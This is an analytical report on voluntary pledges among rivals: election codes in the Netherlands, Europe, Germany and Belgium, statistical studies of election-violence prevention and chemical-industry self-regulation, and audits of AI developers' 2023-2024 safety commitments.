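In October 2020 the Dutch House of Representatives unanimously asked the government to regulate the transparency of online advertisements. An election was due the following March, too soon for a law, so the interior ministry invited the parties in parliament to write a voluntary code, with International IDEA as broker. The institute spoke to each party separately, drafted a text from what they said and proposed compromises where they disagreed. Eleven of the 13 parties in parliament signed, together with Facebook, Google, Snapchat and TikTok. The minister published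 the code on 9 February 2021 (Stapel 2021, *New Code of Conduct on transparency of online political advertising*).

The code has 25 commitments. International IDEA's *Codes of Conduct on the Rise* (2024) describes the main ones. Parties promised to reject foreign payments for advertisements, to avoid fake accounts and deceptive messages, and to keep microtargeting within ethical limits. The platforms promised to disclose who had placed an advertisement and what it was worth, partly through public archives. Including the platforms was sensible because they hold the records, so a party would have needed a platform's help to hide its spending.

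It is much harder to say whether the parties kept their promises. International IDEA credits the code with making more information available about who bought advertisements, what they spent and how many people they reached, but it brokered the code and acknowledges that comparing the effects of such pledges needs further research. On this point it cites an article from the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch research institute, but the article's title calls for more transparency about microtargeting.

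Vrancken (2022), in *Theme Analysis of Political Facebook Ads in the 2021 Dutch General Election*, used Facebook's archive to study what the parties' advertisements were about, and noted that the archive provides only estimates and basic information. An outsider can use such data to check whether a party declared an advertisement and roughly how much it paid. To check whether the party targeted voters ethically, an outsider would need far more detail and an agreed definition of "ethically".

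In the Netherlands, as in Peru, a law followed the voluntary pledge. Since 10 October 2025 an EU regulation has required political advertisements to carry a label and identify who paid for them, so Dutch voters no longer have to rely on the code for this basic information. Open State Foundation's *De invoering van transparantie over politieke reclames heeft nog last van kinderziektes* (2025) reported teething problems on the first day. A Dutch bill to implement the regulation was still before parliament in April 2026, according to Tweede Kamer's *Advies Afdeling advisering Raad van State en nader rapport* (2026).

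### Who writes a code, and International IDEA's checklist

Parties in two neighbouring countries refused to make a similar deal in the same year. In France the ruling party drafted pledges on disinformation, hate speech and foreign interference and invited the other parties to endorse them. They didn't, and the pledges remained the ruling party's own. In Germany a coalition of 22 civil society organisations presented a detailed code to the parties before the 2021 election, but the parties declined to sign it. Instead, six of their general secretaries issued a one-paragraph joint declaration against foreign interference and disinformation, and several parties published their own codes.

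International IDEA concludes that parties commit to standards they have helped to write and resist those that others have written for them. The three cases fit this conclusion, but they also differ in other ways that may have affected the outcomes. The Dutch parties had already voted for regulation, so they could expect a law if they did nothing. In France, the request to endorse a text came from the party the opposition was trying to defeat, so the opposition might have refused even if it agreed with the text.

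The institute turned these lessons into a 15-step checklist for anyone drawing up a code. Much of it concerns the negotiation: identify who matters, secure support across the parties, engage a neutral facilitator, agree on a timetable and let the signatories write the pledges together. Later steps ask for specific and measurable commitments, compliance within each party, publicity, independent monitoring and a review after the election. The institute says, for example, that a spending limit is easier to check than a promise to keep microtargeting within undefined ethical limits, which is the kind of promise the Dutch parties had made.

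None of the 15 steps is a penalty, but the institute advises drafters to consider how to hold signatories to account, for instance through an independent body. Where there is no such body, it expects peer pressure to provide some accountability.

The People's Pledge would score badly on this checklist. It had no neutral facilitator or official monitor, and a party lawyer seems to have typed it. But it had a commitment that anyone could measure and a penalty for breaking it. The checklist may be a better guide to getting signatures than to getting compliance. The 2024 European Parliament election gave the institute a chance to try its method on a larger scale.

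### The European code of 2024 and its clause on AI images

The ten European political parties, which are alliances of like-minded national parties, signed the European code. In February 2024 International IDEA presented the Dutch experience to them at a meeting with Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission. All ten then helped draft the code, which has 14 commitments, according to International IDEA's *Driving ethical campaign standards for 2024 European elections*. Nine signed at a ceremony in Brussels on 9 April, two months before the vote. The Brussels Times' *EU strengthens rules on campaigning ahead of 2024 elections* reported that the tenth, the far-right Identity and Democracy, signed off camera. The party's members included France's Rassemblement National, Italy's Lega and the Alternative for Germany (AfD).

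International IDEA's *Code of Conduct for the 2024 European Parliament Elections* (2024) contains two commitments on AI. In the first, the signatories promised not to use deceptive audio, images or video to fake or alter candidates or officials, whether or not AI had produced them. Under the same clause, AI-generated content "is only permitted when clearly labelled". The second commitment is to consider training party staff and giving citizens a way to report misuse.

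Signatories also had to remove content that broke the code, "promote independent observation" of their conduct and review the campaign together afterwards. The code set no penalty and appointed no monitor, so checking compliance was left to journalists, researchers and voters.

Identity and Democracy broke the labelling rule. In *Far-right parties employed generative AI ahead of European Parliament elections* (2024), DFRLab, a research group that investigates online disinformation, identified dozens of AI images in the alliance's posts, many of them showing migrants "invading" Europe. Only one was labelled. The alliance had been using such images since at least autumn 2023, before it made the promise, so the earliest ones weren't breaches. But it didn't start labelling them after it signed.

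*Artificial Elections* (Romano, Schueler et al., 2024), a study by the research organisation AI Forensics, examined the official channels of 38 French parties and coalitions from 1 May to 28 June 2024. These included 38 websites and 138 accounts on Facebook, Instagram, X, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn. Three investigators looked for signs of AI in each suspicious image and discussed the doubtful ones. They then ran each image through two detection tools and a reverse image search, and counted it as AI-generated only if the results all supported their own judgement.

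They found 51 posts with AI images, 25 of them unique. Reconquête, a far-right party, had 33, with 11 each on Facebook, Instagram and X. Les Patriotes, which wants France to leave the EU, had nine, mostly reposts of other users' images. Rassemblement National had seven, while L'Alliance Rurale and the centrist Union des Démocrates et Indépendants had one each. Neither the parties nor the platforms had labelled any of the 51.

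The true number was probably higher. The investigators left out images they suspected were AI-generated but couldn't prove, and Euronews (2024) noted that the study didn't cover candidates' personal posts. Rassemblement National's count of seven is also too low, because a separate campaign brand, "L'Europe sans eux" (Europe without them), published most of its AI images through its own accounts.

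Romano and colleagues say the images went against the European code, and the European Commission's *Report on the 2024 elections to the European Parliament* (2025) says the same of unlabelled AI images. The Commission counts 131 such items from several investigations, including the one by Romano and colleagues, and attributes them mainly to five national parties in France, Belgium and Italy.

But most of these parties had not made the promise. The code binds European parties and "any member parties signing up to it", and International IDEA lists only seven national parties that signed up, none of them French or Italian. A European party only had to encourage its members to observe the code, not make sure that they did. The study period also runs past 9 June, when voting for the European Parliament ended, into the campaign for a French parliamentary election that the code didn't cover. The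 51 posts are good evidence that the code failed to change how French parties campaigned, but far fewer than 51 were broken promises.

This gap between the European parties and their members is worse than the gap between leaders and activists in Ghana, where the parties signed for their own organisations. In European elections the national parties choose the candidates and run most of the campaign, so the ten signatories had promised restraint in a contest they largely did not control.

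Late discovery weakened the code further. The images were public, but few people could tell how they were made, and Romano and colleagues found little questioning of them in the comments. DFRLab published its findings on 11 June, two days after the polls closed, and AI Forensics published on 4 July. Rivals who wanted to campaign on Identity and Democracy's broken promise would have had to prove the breach themselves before the vote.

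The parties' own accounts of their compliance allow a rough test of the prediction that rivals keep visible promises more often than hidden ones. The code asked them to publish, preferably on their websites, what they spent on political advertising and where the money came from. Anyone can check a website for this information, yet only three of the ten European parties told the Commission that they had published it. Others may have done so without reporting it, but this hardly suggests that visibility alone secures compliance. Perhaps nobody checked the websites for missing information.

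AI Forensics repeated its study before the French municipal elections of March 2026. *Artificial Elections 2.0* (2026) found that most of the parties' AI content still had no label, even where the file carried a hidden watermark that identified it as AI-made. Parties on the right and far right still used AI most, but Renaissance, the party of President Emmanuel Macron, was now one of the heaviest users. In 2024 AI Forensics had found no AI images on its channels. Renaissance may have given up its restraint after watching rivals go unpunished, but it might have started using AI images anyway, because the European code had covered only the 2024 election and the images had become better and more common in the meantime.

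### Promises not to work with a party

Some rivals pledge to rule out a coalition partner instead of a campaign method. When two parties both refuse to govern with an extremist party, they make it harder for that party to gain power. Either of them could gain by breaking the pledge, because the extremists' seats might give it a majority it couldn't otherwise reach.

Before Germany's early election of 2025, several parties, not including the AfD, concluded a fairness agreement on how they would campaign. In a separate promise, Friedrich Merz, who led the opposition Christian Democrats, told parliament in late 2024 that he wanted no majorities that depended on the AfD, not even accidental ones. He suggested that his party, the Social Democrats and the Greens bring to a vote only what they had agreed on beforehand. In January 2025, after a fatal knife attack, he put a motion for stricter migration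 policy to a vote without such an agreement, and it passed with the AfD's support.

The Social Democrats and Greens said that Merz had broken his word. As they read his promise, he had committed to avoiding a majority that needed AfD votes, and had then knowingly brought one about. Merz replied that he had not negotiated with the AfD and would not govern with it, and that a right policy didn't become wrong because the wrong people voted for it. On this reading, he had promised not to cooperate with the AfD and had kept that promise.

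Merz's reply is consistent with a promise not to form a coalition with the AfD, but not with what he had said in 2024, since an accidental majority is one that nobody has negotiated. A better defence is that he had offered mutual restraint in a speech, without signatures or an agreed text, and that circumstances had changed. That defence would amount to an escape clause he hadn't mentioned when he made the offer.

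In Belgium, the other Flemish parties agreed in 1989 not to govern with Vlaams Blok, a far-right party that wanted an independent Flanders. The agreement, known as the *cordon sanitaire*, soon broke down, but the parties later renewed it. It has since kept the party, now called Vlaams Belang, out of every national government, though there have been exceptions in local government in recent years.

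The agreement may not be the only reason other parties refused to govern with Vlaams Blok. Many Belgian politicians would have refused even without a promise, because they found its views repugnant or feared losing their own voters. Any national government also needs French-speaking parties, which had little reason to join one with a party that wanted to break up the country. A party that wanted to defect nationally would therefore have struggled to find partners. In a town hall, a single local partner may be enough, and national leaders have less control over the people who decide, so the local exceptions are roughly what the theory predicts.

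### Did the visible promises last?

Whether everyone could see a breach at once does not fully explain which pledges lasted. The table sets out the cases.

| Pledge | When rivals could see a breach | Cost of a breach | Pull towards breaking it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's Pledge, 2012 | At once, for broadcast advertisements | Half the cost of the advertisement | Help from outside groups | Two payments, then little outside advertising |
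| Dutch code, 2021 | Partly, through advertising archives | Criticism | Two parties in parliament had not signed | Too little evidence to judge |
| European code, 2024 | After expert checks, mostly published after the vote | Criticism | National parties that had not signed used AI images | One signatory broke the labelling rule |
| Merz's statement, 2024 | At once, in a parliamentary vote | Criticism | AfD votes could pass a motion | Disputed breach within months |
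| Belgian refusal since 1989 | At once, when a coalition forms | Criticism and the loss of other partners | The excluded party's seats | Early collapse, then long survival nationally |

The People's Pledge and the renewed Belgian refusal support the claim. So does the European rule on AI labels, since breaches were hard to recognise and a signatory ignored it. But the German vote took place in public, and so did the collapse of the first Belgian agreement, whose terms were as easy to check as those of the later one that survived. Officials in Nepal broke the 2022 code just as openly. Visibility may be necessary for a pledge to last, but it is clearly not enough.

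Breaches in Germany and Nepal were visible, but the penalty did not exceed the gain. Merz could expect criticism from parties that were already campaigning against him. He could also hope to win back voters who preferred the AfD's position on migration, which fits the prediction that signatories defect more often when an outsider is gaining at their expense. In Belgium, by contrast, a party that broke the agreement at the national level risked losing the partners it needed to form a government.

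The People's Pledge is the only one of the five with an automatic penalty. Once an advertisement had run, its cost determined what Brown owed, so nobody had to decide whether he had meant to benefit from it or whether the breach was serious enough to punish. He could have refused to pay, but that would have been a second, clearer breach, and it would have freed Warren to accept outside help too. Because Brown paid, Warren had no reason to retaliate, and the pledge continued.

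An automatic penalty needs a trigger that both sides can recognise without an investigation. Two AI developers could agree that either would pay a fixed sum if it released a major model without publishing its safety tests, since a release is public and a missing report is easy to spot. The same penalty wouldn't work against a lab that skipped tests on a model it kept for its own staff. Unlabelled AI images are an intermediate case, because someone has to establish how an image was made before the penalty can apply.

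The comparison also favours short pledges. Brown and Warren had to keep theirs for less than a year, and Brown declined to make the pledge again the first time he faced the same choice in a new race. Only the Belgian parties kept a promise through many elections, even though the excluded party's seats remained tempting. Their case is the best evidence here that rivals can sustain restraint for decades, although most of them may never have wanted the excluded party as a partner.

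## Statistical studies of election pacts and self-policing industries

The Belgian parties may have kept their promise because they gave up little by doing so, and a larger sample doesn't remove that kind of doubt. Rivals choose whether to sign a pledge, so those who sign already differ from those who don't. Comparing the two groups without accounting for these differences can make a useful pledge look harmful or a useless one look effective.

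### Why a simple count misleads

Election codes are often a response to trouble. About 17 per cent of national elections since 1945 have involved serious violence that killed civilians, according to earlier research cited in *Precarious Paths to Democracy* (Olafsdottir 2025). Mediators and donors concentrate on countries where they expect such violence. Olafsdottir adds that the number of violent elections has kept rising. Party codes have spread too, but because they are often adopted where violence is already expected, the parallel rise does not show that codes cause violence.

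Other pledges attract signatories who would have behaved well anyway, as may have happened in Sierra Leone in 1996. A simple count then overstates the pledge's effect.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 100 elections are risky and 100 are calm. Without a code, 50 of the risky ones and 10 of the calm ones turn violent. In each group, a code prevents violence in one in five of the elections that would otherwise turn violent.

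| Who adopts the code | Violent elections with the code | Violent elections without it | What the code seems to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties in all the risky elections | 40% | 10% | Quadruple the violence |
| Parties in all the calm elections | 8% | 50% | Cut it by 84% |
| Parties in a random half of each group | 24% | 30% | Cut it by 20% |

Only the last comparison gives the right answer, because in it the risk of violence is unrelated to who adopts the code. This is why choosing at random which places to observe in Ghana was so useful.

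Timing can also make a code look more effective than it is. If parties sign one after an exceptionally violent election, the next election will probably be calmer whether or not the code works, because exceptional violence is partly due to chance.

Among companies, selection begins at the industry level, because only some industries write a code. In a study of American trade associations, Nash explains that environmental codes have emerged only in industries that the public and the government see as lacking self-control, untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. Within such an industry, a company may join because it is already clean or because it has something to hide.

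Researchers who can't assign pledges at random can reduce the problem by estimating what makes a pledge likely and adjusting for it, comparing places that faced similar risks, or following the same company before and after it joins. But they can't adjust for a difference that nobody has measured, such as how much a party leader wanted peace before signing.

### Elections with United Nations help

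Birch and Muchlinski (2017), in *Electoral violence prevention*, applied the first method to a worldwide sample of national elections held between 2003 and 2015 in countries of more than a million people. They searched the project documents of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) for efforts to prevent violence. The UNDP had assisted 99 of the elections, about one in seven.

Birch and Muchlinski sorted the UNDP's work into two types. Capacity building, provided for 46 elections, meant training election officials, police, parties and civic groups. What they call attitude transformation, provided for 26 elections, covered codes of conduct and peace pledges, but also mediation, dialogue and publicity against violence ("peace messaging"). Some elections may have received both types.

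They measured violence using two sources. One rates each election on how far the government and its allies intimidated the opposition, and separately on how much violence came from anyone else. The other counts reported physical attacks during the ten months around the vote. Their statistical model first estimates how likely each election was to receive UNDP help, then adjusts the comparison for that likelihood. It also accounts for fraud, corruption, the exclusion of ethnic groups, election type, region and earlier levels of violence.

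Elections with attitude programmes had less state violence. Their violence ratings were 0.86 points lower on a four-point scale, more than a quarter of its range, and state forces carried out about 0.7 fewer attacks. In elections with training, non-state groups carried out about 1.3 fewer attacks, although the ratings showed no clear effect.

There was also weak evidence that attitude programmes increased violence by non-state groups. The effect appeared only in the count of attacks and was barely statistically significant.

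The result for state violence is what supporters of party codes hope for. Birch and Muchlinski suggest that a public promise binds the government morally and makes the election less threatening to its opponents. The result also fits the case histories from Ghana and Nigeria, where national leaders kept their word better than local activists did. A government can order its police to hold back, but an opposition leader has much less control over a crowd. The International Republican Institute's *Six Approaches to Preventing and Mitigating Electoral Violence* (2023) says that elites routinely and deliberately use violence near a vote. If so, a pledge by leaders is at least aimed at the people who use it.

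There are good reasons not to read the estimate as the effect of a code, however:

- Birch and Muchlinski put codes in the same category as mediation and peace messaging. With only 26 elections in the whole category, the effect could come entirely from the mediators.
- They counted only UNDP programmes. An election whose parties had written a code by themselves, or with another organisation's help, would count as having none.
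- Their adjustment deals with why the UNDP assisted an election, but not with why that election got dialogue and pledges instead of training. A government that plans to attack its opponents can refuse to host peace talks. The governments that agreed may therefore have been less violent to begin with, and data on earlier violence would reveal only part of the difference.
- The best predictor of UNDP help was a weak election authority. But Birch and Muchlinski also argue that weak authorities lead to violence, so the model can't cleanly separate the effect of the help from the effect of the weakness that attracted it.

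The smaller studies they review have mixed results. Opitz, Fjelde and Höglund found less violence in southern African elections where the election authority regularly brought the parties together to discuss problems. This supports the fortnightly meetings that Namibia's code required, though perhaps only parties that are already fairly peaceful will keep attending such meetings. Von Borzyskowski found that UN technical help to election authorities reduced violence after the vote in Latin America and Africa between 1990 and 2008, which suggests that a credible vote count matters as well as a promise to accept the result.

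### Three hundred towns in Kenya and Liberia

Countries differ in too many ways for any model to adjust for all of them. Claes and von Borzyskowski (2018), in *What Works in Preventing Election Violence*, instead compared towns within the same country. Their study was a project of the US Institute of Peace (USIP), which had complained in *Keeping Elections Peaceful Ahead of the Crisis* (2017) that people who try to prevent election violence often choose their methods by intuition or impulse.

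Researchers picked 300 towns and neighbourhoods in nine counties of Kenya and Liberia, all at some risk of violence during the 2017 elections. Only some then received prevention programmes. Interviewers spoke to about 2,100 people, including elders, teachers, religious leaders and drivers, before the first round of voting and again after the last. They asked what violence had occurred, which programmes had reached the town and what people thought of the police, the parties and the election officials.

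Claes and von Borzyskowski tested seven tools separately:

| Tool | Less violence in Liberia? | Less violence in Kenya? |
|---|---|---|
| Well-run election administration | Yes | Yes |
| Police with enough resources and local contacts | Yes | Yes |
| Civic and voter education | Yes | No |
| Youth programmes | Yes | No |
| Election observers | No | No |
| Peace messaging | No | No |
| Meetings between politicians and voters | No | No |

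The list doesn't include codes of conduct between parties. The closest thing to a pledge of restraint was a set of cards, used in the civic education, on which Liberians promised to register, vote and behave peacefully. Like a pledge, peace messaging asks people to renounce violence, but nobody has to promise anything and no rival gives anything up in return. Its failure is a reason to doubt appeals to good intentions, but it doesn't show that a bargain between parties would fail.

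In experiments in Ghana, observers reduced fraud and violence at the polling stations they watched, which makes their failure in Kenya and Liberia more surprising. One likely reason is that 91 per cent of the people interviewed in those two countries had seen or heard of observers, which left few unobserved towns for comparison. Observers may also choose to go where they expect trouble. Or violence may have moved from a watched polling station to an unwatched street in the same town, in which case a survey of the whole town would show no improvement.

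Similar doubts apply to the tools that seemed to work. Towns where residents talked more with the police had less violence, but officers can also hold friendly conversations more easily in a peaceful town. The same people reported both the programmes and the violence, so those who trusted the authorities may have described both favourably.

Even so, the police finding is hard to dismiss, because Claes and von Borzyskowski also describe how badly policing can go wrong. Kenya's police behaved well during the campaign, but after the disputed result in August they responded to protests with excessive force, and observers held them responsible for most of the killings. More police on the streets coincided with less violence in Liberia but not in Kenya. The officers' behavior made the difference, so a party code that relies on the police to protect both sides depends on people who haven't signed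 it.

Liberia also had a code for public officials, which required appointed officials to resign two or three years before running for president. Enforcing it caused a dispute, and many people thought the governing party wanted to restrict competition. The election commission rejected 24 candidates, but later let 22 of them run after the Supreme Court ruled that the breaches weren't serious enough to exclude them. This calmed the dispute. Disqualification is a much stronger sanction than the warning letters Nepal's commission sent in 2022, but it can endanger the peace when one side suspects the election commission of bias.

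An earlier USIP study compared five elections held in 2013 and 2014, in Bangladesh, Honduras, Malawi, Moldova and Thailand, which had similar levels of risk but different levels of violence. It also found support for competent police and election officials as a means of preventing violence, but no link between peace messaging and the amount of violence.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

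Studies of companies can test a pledge more directly, because a trade association knows which companies have joined and a government may measure what they do. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans who thought well of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and most people didn't distinguish one company from another.

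In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association therefore created Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes that every member had to adopt. The codes contained more than 100 management practices, such as planning for emergencies and working to reduce waste, but did not specify how much waste had to fall. Each company assessed its own progress and sent in a report signed by its chief executive, with no outside check. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme but had never done so.

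King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this was enough. Since 1987, American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whether or not they have signed a voluntary pledge. King and Lenox used these reports up to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

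They weighted chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below that prediction. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores.

Companies that were larger, specialised in chemicals or had familiar names joined more often. (King and Lenox measured familiarity by asking business students which companies or brands they recognised.) These companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But companies that polluted more than their competitors also joined more often, as did those in dirtier lines of business.

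A raw comparison of emissions would therefore have made Responsible Care look worse than it was, as in the first row of the invented example. King and Lenox avoided this by comparing how quickly companies improved from year to year, adjusting for how dirty each had been at the start.

Members improved more slowly than similar non-members, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where companies typically differed by about 0.8. Over six years, that gap would add up to about a third of the typical difference between companies.

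Actual emissions followed a similar pattern. After 1989, non-members cut theirs by about 11 percentage points a year more than they had before, while members cut theirs by only about 2 points more, which is close to no change.

King and Lenox are more confident that the programme failed to help than that it did harm. When they looked only at changes within each company, members still did worse, but the difference could have been due to chance. That method relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have been more careful about reporting their emissions in 1990. If so, they looked dirtier than they were, and some of their apparent failure to improve comes from an error in the starting figures. The data covered only toxic releases, so members could have done better on worker safety or transport.

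The pledge may also have changed the behaviour of companies that didn't sign. The industry's total emissions, adjusted for toxicity, fell by almost half over the decade. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn the attention of campaigners and regulators to non-members, who then cleaned up faster. If so, the programme reduced pollution even though its members kept their promise badly. Comparing signatories with outsiders can't detect such an effect, and displaced registration fraud posed the same problem in Ghana.

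### Why companies join and stay

King and Lenox attribute members' slow progress to what companies gained by joining. After an accident, a member could point to the programme as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. Membership also made good and bad companies look alike to outsiders who couldn't inspect their plants, so a dirty company could get much of the benefit by adopting the codes only on paper. If dirty companies had joined because they had the most to learn from the others, they should have improved faster.

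Companies outside the programme also benefited from any improvement in the industry's reputation, at no cost to themselves. Yet members didn't leave in large numbers. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, a study of ten years of chemical industry data, finds that they seemed to stay because they wanted the programme to survive, rather than for a benefit that only members received. A company as large as DuPont has so much at stake in the industry's reputation that supporting the programme may be worthwhile even if others contribute nothing.

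The theory's simple threshold for large groups assumes all members are the same size, so it misses this possibility. The theory also treats leaving a pledge and breaking it as much the same, but in Responsible Care a company could remain a member in good standing for years while doing very little.

The association had limited means of changing this. Rival companies that agree to punish a member can look like a cartel, and American antitrust law often restricts the penalties they may impose. Unlike parties that promise to campaign peacefully, AI developers also face this problem, so they may need someone else to impose the penalties.

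Responsible Care later became stricter. By 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, its representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Lenox credited the industry's overall progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King writes that a federal report credited his research with Lenox with directly helping the programme improve. He adds that successful programmes usually have impartial checks, a way to revise the rules, and a government or campaign group that can discipline members.

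### When factories keep a promise to police themselves

Responsible Care had neither inspectors nor penalties, so its record can't show which of the two it needed. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities that were subject to both under the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had promised to look for their own violations, and the study examined what made them follow through.

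Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep it.

An earlier paper by Toffel and Short examined whether such promises reduce pollution. According to Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008), facilities that made commitments under the EPA's self-policing programme had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. There was strong evidence of this effect at facilities with clean records, but no sign of it at those with worse records.

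One explanation for why threats made promises less reliable is that a threatened company signs to placate the regulator, while a company that signs freely is more likely to mean it. Short and Toffel favour another, that heavy-handed enforcement can weaken a company's own sense of obligation. The threat they studied came before the promise, whereas Brown's fine under the People's Pledge came after a breach and he had agreed to it in advance, so their result is not an argument against penalties of that kind.

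Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else*, an article on the research, attributes the main finding to regulators' "watchful eyes more than their shaking fists". Short told Ruvinsky that activists can do some of the watching. They can do so only where there is something to see, such as a smokestack or a public register of emissions. No equivalent register lists the safety tests that AI developers skip.

The earlier paper also found that regulators inspected the self-policing facilities less. Sending inspectors elsewhere makes sense if the facilities have improved. But close surveillance is one of the conditions that made companies keep their word, so a government that rewards a pledge with fewer inspections may undermine it. The same could happen to the AI developers' commitments if governments treated them as a substitute for inspections.

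### The nuclear operators' institute

The usual example of self-regulation that works is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American power companies set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees concluded in his detailed history of INPO that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. He called the book *Hostages of Each Other* because a disaster at one company's reactor could turn the public against all of them.

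Chemical companies shared a reputation too, but that didn't make Responsible Care work. King and Lenox point out that there were fewer nuclear operators, and that they competed less with one another because the government regulated their business. A company that spent more on safety therefore ran less risk of losing customers to one that didn't. The institute also inspected plants itself and compared them with their peers, instead of relying on companies' own accounts, and insurers had money at stake in the results.

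Most importantly, INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. A shutdown hurts a power company far more than embarrassment in front of other chief executives. INPO didn't need the power to punish its members because the commission could order one.

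Rees's account is a case history, with no comparison group of nuclear operators who stayed outside. The companies might have become safer anyway after Three Mile Island, especially with a regulator pressing them. The contrast with Responsible Care makes sense, but the two industries differ in too many ways to tell which difference was decisive. Like the nuclear operators, AI developers are few and run the risk that an accident at one would damage them all, but they compete much more fiercely.

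### Where elections and industries disagree

Both sets of studies suggest that restraint is more likely where there is a capable authority outside the pledge. Towns in Kenya and Liberia had less violence where election officials and police did their work well, and American factories kept their promises more often where regulators watched closely. Other advantages of well-run places may explain part of this pattern. But it appears in both a survey of African towns and American pollution records, which have different sources of error.

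Statistical studies disagree about whether promises work without sanctions. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program produced no detectable improvement among its members, whereas elections with UN-backed dialogue and pledges had less state violence. The simplest explanation is that the pledges did not cause the lower violence, either because governments already willing to show restraint were more likely to make them or because mediators caused it.

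If the finding about election pledges is right, the theory offers some reasons for the difference. An election pledge often needs only a governing party and its main rivals to sign, lasts for one campaign and forbids acts that people can see. Responsible Care had well over 100 members, no end date and no required level of emissions. Foreign observers also judge a government soon after the vote, while King and Lenox published their results about a decade after the chemical companies signed.

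Violence statistics cover everyone in a country, including people no party controls, so a party may keep its promise in an election that still turns violent. Emissions, by contrast, come from plants that the signatory owns. This should have made the chemical companies' pledge easier to keep, which makes their poor record more worrying.

None of these methods would work well on the AI accord of 2026, whose few signatories all signed on the same day. It would be hard to tell whether the accord changed their conduct, because there are few similar companies to compare them with and rapid changes in the technology will affect signatories and outsiders alike.

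## Audits of what AI developers promised in 2023 and 2024

Several outside groups have tried to compare what AI developers did with what they promised in 2023 and 2024. Such an audit can show whether a company did what the text of its pledge required, but not whether the pledge changed its behaviour.

### What the two pledges asked and left open

Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Besides attacking their own models to find dangers, which specialists call red-teaming, they promised to:

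- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it)
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-made sound and images
- publish reports on significant new models, including their safety tests
- research harms to society, such as bias
- use AI on problems such as climate change.

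The White House text doesn't specify how much testing is enough or what result should stop a release. A company could test a model, find it dangerous, release it anyway and still claim to have kept the promise to test. The clauses that mention particular models cover only those more powerful overall than any already released, so a company that was catching up with the leader had no obligations under them. In the version for the September signatories, these clauses cover models more powerful than the company's own best. Some of the promises call for outside oversight, but Fortune (2023) pointed out at the time that they didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

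The Seoul commitments of May 2024 added a rule for stopping. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before a summit in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced them. If nothing could keep the risk below the threshold, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

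Each company chose its own thresholds, judged its own models against them, and could withhold commercially sensitive information. The text published by the UK government also allows the companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve, provided the companies explain the changes publicly. The promise not to develop or deploy is in paragraph IV, so a company can argue that it may revise even that promise. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), OpenAI's Anna Makanju said that the company was "particularly glad" about the emphasis on refining approaches alongside the science.

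### Thirty questions for sixteen companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight promises into 30 yes/no questions. The promise to red-team becomes three questions: whether the company tests its models itself, whether it brings in outside testers, and whether the testing covers every danger the pledge lists. The paper answers all 30 questions for each of the 16 companies, using public documents available by the end of 2024.

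Two researchers answered each question independently, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The two disagreed on 117 of the 480 answers, about a quarter. People answering at random would disagree on about half, so the wording of the pledge left a lot of room for judgement. Small gaps between companies therefore mean little, including OpenAI's lead over Anthropic, which comes from a single answer.

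| Signed | Companies and scores (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon 67, Meta 67, Inflection 37 | 69 |
| September 2023 | IBM 53, Nvidia 50, Salesforce 50, Palantir 47, Cohere 43, Scale AI 40, Adobe 37, Stability AI 37 | 45 |
| July 2024 | Apple 13 | 13 |

The average over all 16 was 53 per cent. (The text of the study gives 37 per cent for both Palantir and Scale AI, but only the higher figures in its tables produce the published averages.)

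The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 for the rest. The forum publishes technical guidance that may help its members comply, but they are also among the largest or most safety-minded developers. Extra time doesn't explain much of the gap between the first two cohorts, because both had more than 15 months before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven companies' business already fitted the promises better, which would be another instance of the selection problem.

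The scores varied even more by promise:

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Make AI-made sound and images recognisable | 92% |
| Publish reports on new models | 64% |
| Research harms to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Red-team models | 35% |
| Use AI on society's greatest problems | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 23% |

The highest score is partly an artefact of the scoring, because half of the companies didn't make models that produce sound or images and got the points for having nothing to label. The eight that did make such models still averaged 84 per cent, and six of them sit on the steering committee of a coalition that sets labelling standards.

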